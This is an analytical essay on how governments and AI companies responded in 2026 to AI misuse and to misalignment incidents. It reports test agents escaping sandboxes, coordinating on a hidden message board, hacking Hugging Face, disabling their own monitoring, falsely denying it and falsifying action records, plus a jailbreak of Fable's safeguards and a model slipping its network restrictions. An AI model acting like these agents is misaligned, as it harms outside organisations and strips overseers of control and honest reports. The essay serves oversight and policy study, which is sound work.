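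Later that week the government imposed export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable, after Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a shared scale for grading jailbreaks. Around the same time, officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI put it on general release on 9 July, after talks about its safeguards.

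Fear of future misuse therefore led to stronger federal action than the misuse that had already happened. One likely reason is that officials could order an American company to switch off its product, whereas GTG-1002 worked for a foreign state and JadePuffer's operators were unknown. The agencies that lost most were Mexican, which gave Congress less reason to act, while Mythos seemed to threaten American banks. The one time a government took a leading model off the market, it was responding to feared misuse, so someone who looked only at the reaction to actual attacks would have wrongly concluded that governments were ignoring AI misuse.

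The government checked GPT-5.6 Sol for what customers might do with it. Within days of its release, copies of the model were helping to attack another company without any customer's involvement.

### Agents that acted on their own

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another, and they had fewer safeguards than the versions OpenAI sells. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. The agents found ways to message each other and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was graded.

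In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents had also taken full control of one of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them. A few agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

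OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, a team there saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared service. Security staff repaired it and let the tests resume without understanding what had happened. OpenAI says one of its own alerts led to the discovery on 19 July, but according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

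OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, and other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. According to a Chinese newspaper article, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had reached real outside systems. Two of the affected organisations did not notice until Anthropic told them. On 6 August Meta said that one of its models had also hacked another company, according to a news item carried by SHOOTonline.

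More cases at OpenAI became public in the autumn. One of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Condon (2026) describes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* how agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer, though they seem to have obtained only public information.

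In October OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026).

### What the companies changed

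OpenAI first responded by stopping its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It let projects resume as each met new security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

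The Hugging Face break-in was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules. That level of skill would make Astra more dangerous whether a criminal directed it or it acted alone.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. When the system raised its most serious kind of alert, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work.

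On 20 September an OpenAI research model got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot outside the company. Five days later OpenAI announced a second pause, covering training and evaluation of its latest models. It abandoned the training run involved and said it expected to pause again. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The same document introduced *safety cases*, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that by 1 October OpenAI was training its models offline and could stop their output within 35 seconds of an order.

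Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. But earlier that year, in February 2026, it had withdrawn its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not. The organisers of a statement against the company cited this decision in November, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

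When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were delaying some releases or limiting them to selected partners, but neither was stopping. The leading companies had signed a joint letter about "pacing" AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic later called for a slowdown. No law required either of OpenAI's pauses, and OpenAI decided when to end them.

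### What governments did after July

On 3 August the leaders of a House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all data about the incident. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had already called for mandatory safety tests and mandatory disclosure of security incidents.

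OpenAI's head of global affairs said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements and would support state laws in the meantime. President Trump was less keen on regulation. In late September he agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

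The administration chose voluntary commitments, and on 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

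California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then withheld details from investigators. Xinhua adds that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer had found.

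The lawsuit asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two would owe a total of $400,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. A court might count many more violations, for example by counting each misled customer as one. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and obey court orders to change its practices, which could matter far more than the penalties.

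Congress had passed no comparable law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

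Here are the main events and responses together.

| Event | Harm or threat | Main response | Date of response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Several successful state-backed hacks | Congressional hearing | Late 2025 | No |
| Attacks on Mexican agencies | Hundreds of millions of stolen records | Very little in Washington | None | No |
| JadePuffer | Automated ransomware | Very little | None | No |
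| Mythos and Fable | Possible attacks on banks and other networks | Executive order, then export controls | June 2026 | Order: on agencies only. Controls: yes, for about two weeks |
| Hugging Face break-in | Five customer datasets accessed | First OpenAI pause, official letters, California lawsuit | July to November 2026 | Pause: no. Lawsuit: undecided |
| Medicare portal breach | Minor direct effects | Australian plans for stricter rules | Autumn 2026 | Not yet |
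| September escape | Contact with an outside chatbot | Second OpenAI pause | September 2026 | No |
| Disabled monitoring | Weaker oversight of agents | OpenAI disclosure, cited in California's lawsuit | October and November 2026 | Lawsuit: undecided |

The White House accord is missing because it followed both kinds of warning, and nobody can assign it to one of them with confidence.

### Is the comparison fair?

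The US government barely reacted when the attacker in Mexico stole hundreds of millions of records, while agents that accessed five datasets at Hugging Face set off two months of pauses, letters and new rules. Misalignment drew the stronger reaction for the size of the incident, but that may not explain the difference, because the incidents differed in several ways besides whether a person or an AI chose to hack.

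Hugging Face first treated the break-in as an ordinary crime. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward five days later, Hugging Face's chief executive said he was sure there had been no malicious intent. The calls for regulation that Kahn and Forlini describe followed OpenAI's announcement. Comparing the responses before and after the announcement comes close to the direct comparison of misuse and misalignment that psychologists have not yet run. But the announcement also revealed that one of the world's best-known companies was responsible, which may have contributed to the calls for regulation.

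The break-in was a cyberattack caused by misalignment, so it worried even people who had never thought much about AI systems' aims. The heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency were already concerned about AI hacking because of Mythos. A misaligned system that quietly distorted medical research would not raise that concern, and might get a much weaker response than the Hugging Face agents did.

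The order of the incidents also mattered. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the break-in might not have led to regulation by itself, but it came only months after Mythos had alarmed policymakers. State officials were already paying attention too. In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office had announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harms to consumers (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If the Hugging Face break-in had happened in November 2025 and the GTG-1002 campaign in July 2026, the reactions might have been more similar.

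*What Makes a Warning Shot?* puts more weight on publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their agents' break-ins prominently and stressed their importance, whereas Anthropic never published a dedicated alert about the Mexican attacks. A misalignment case supports this explanation. In April, Anthropic disclosed deep inside a 244-page document that Mythos had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. That disclosure caused far less of a stir than the one that followed in July.

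But publicity alone was not enough. Anthropic announced GTG-1002 prominently, and this led to only one hearing. The essay also acknowledges that OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown security flaw, which made their attack more serious than Anthropic's cases. With so few incidents, nobody can separate the effects of misalignment, publicity, timing and skill.

Some of the rules also predate the summer's incidents, so they can't count as responses to them. California passed SB 53, its law on advanced AI, in 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with that law and the European Union's AI Act. Both laws may have made it easier for companies and officials to respond to the incidents.

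Safeguards against misuse made it harder for Hugging Face to deal with misaligned agents. When it tried to analyse the attack, the leading American models refused many of its requests because the requests looked like preparations for hacking. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

### What incident records miss

A longer list of incidents would not settle the comparison. Databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain why a rising count need not mean a rising risk. In simplified form,

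$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{incidents per use} \times \text{amount of use} \times \text{share reported}$$

Suppose a database records 10 AI incidents one year and 40 the next, while AI use triples and the share of incidents reported rises from 20% to 50%. Incidents per use have then fallen by almost half, but a government that looked only at the count would think the danger had quadrupled.

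Self-driving cars are an unusual case in which researchers can check incident counts based on news coverage against official records, because California requires companies that test the cars to report collisions and the distance driven. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with 75 incidents from a news-based database and concluded that statistical models alone could not recover the true level of risk from the news. They recommend that experts use the data to judge which phase a danger has reached, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", as health officials do with diseases. The average report about a self-driving car incident came 170 days after the event. With a similar delay, many AI incidents from the second half of 2026 would not yet be on record in December.

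Few agent incidents come with the figures needed to calculate a rate. Anthropic found three cases in more than 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, but that counts only the cases it found. OpenAI's 80 or more cases have no published number of runs. These figures don't show whose agents misbehave more often, and OpenAI's count may be higher partly because investigators asked for it.

Legal definitions leave out many near misses. Under SB 53, as described in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody, would not qualify under that clause.

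It might qualify under another, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase the risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. But the falsification was directed at an automatic grader, with no sign that it was directed at people, and the test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could argue either side. New York has adopted California's definition, so the same doubt exists there.

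The EU's definition of a serious incident also mostly requires actual harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting near misses involving AI, although aviation and other dangerous industries learn a great deal from their near misses.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote rules for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. A state-backed hacking campaign got the highest rating, "escalate". A case of an autonomous agent pursuing its own strategy got the middle rating, "alert". An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, a near miss involving misuse, got the lowest, "discard". The results show how a system can give a completed attack priority over a warning of something worse, but ten hand-picked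 cases can't show which danger such rules favour in general.

Misuse can also go unnoticed when each act is small. Gomez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which made sexual images of people who had not consented, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, or 160,000 a day. One image would never trigger an international response. They want regulators to group related incidents and to treat some events, such as an AI system helping with a chemical weapon or escaping its developer's control, as emergencies before anyone gets hurt.

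### Which predictions held

Marius Hobbhahn imagined a decade in which the public soon forgets each AI disaster, and the misuse incidents fit that picture fairly well. GTG-1002 dropped out of the news within weeks, and most people never heard of the Mexican attacks. But four months after the Hugging Face break-in, a state was suing over it. Hobbhahn, who now runs the testing company Apollo Research, described the break-in as a wake-up call and clear evidence that nobody knows how to make such agents fully safe.

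The reaction to the Hugging Face attack fits what Schubert and Slovic wrote about unfamiliar dangers, but it is too early to tell whether the alarm will fade with repetition. An investigator wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this warning "might be the last one we get", in which case the strength of later reactions would hardly matter.

People who expected companies to fix misalignment out of self-interest were partly right. OpenAI delayed its research at considerable expense. But it acted only after the agents had attacked another company, almost two months after OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of danger. Improvements spread unevenly through the industry. Anthropic strengthened its security but saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's.

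The prediction that misuse would lead to arrests and lasting new laws was less accurate. The three hacking cases in the table led to neither, at least in the United States. Officials did act forcefully on Mythos, which fits this view, but they were responding to a model's capabilities, and they withdrew the controls within weeks.

In its complaint, California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models without proper oversight. The state thus blames people who can change what happens next, although some people had feared that calling a misalignment incident an accident would excuse the company.

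At least one leading company paused for safety after June 2026, but no serious incident had led to a binding federal law by December. A single correction for sleepwalk bias in forecasts about misalignment would therefore have improved a June forecast that no company would pause, which underestimated the response, but worsened a forecast that an incident would lead to such a law, which overestimated it.

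### Has the danger fallen?

The mitigation share depends on how much risk the letters, pauses and bills remove. The best evidence of a reduction comes from OpenAI's own tests. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same kind of hacking test. Adding the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its newer monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

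Detection seems to have improved in practice too. In July, the agents had been using their rebuilt message board for 11 days when an alert led staff to investigate. In September, the monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later. The September case was simpler and less serious, which may explain some of the difference.

A quick alert helps only if staff can then stop the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September. The 35-second limit that OpenAI announced in November is meant to deal with this. But the October cases, in which agents switched off monitoring, affect the earlier step of detection. Suppose monitors catch 90% of escapes and staff can stop 90% of those, or 81% of all escapes. If agents disable the monitors first in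 a third of cases, the figure drops to 54%.

OpenAI's hundredfold improvement also concerns a failure the company already understood, and a model may fail in another way next time. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the planned fixes, which were outside the scope of their investigation. METR, the evaluation organisation where two of them work, wants future investigators to check whether a developer's fixes address the causes of an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

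There is even less evidence about misuse. Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards to get the export controls lifted, but neither it nor the government has published an estimate of how many attacks the stronger safeguards prevented. No one knows how many hackers moved to other models.

Six companies have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and these auditors could provide the first regular outside checks. However, the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.
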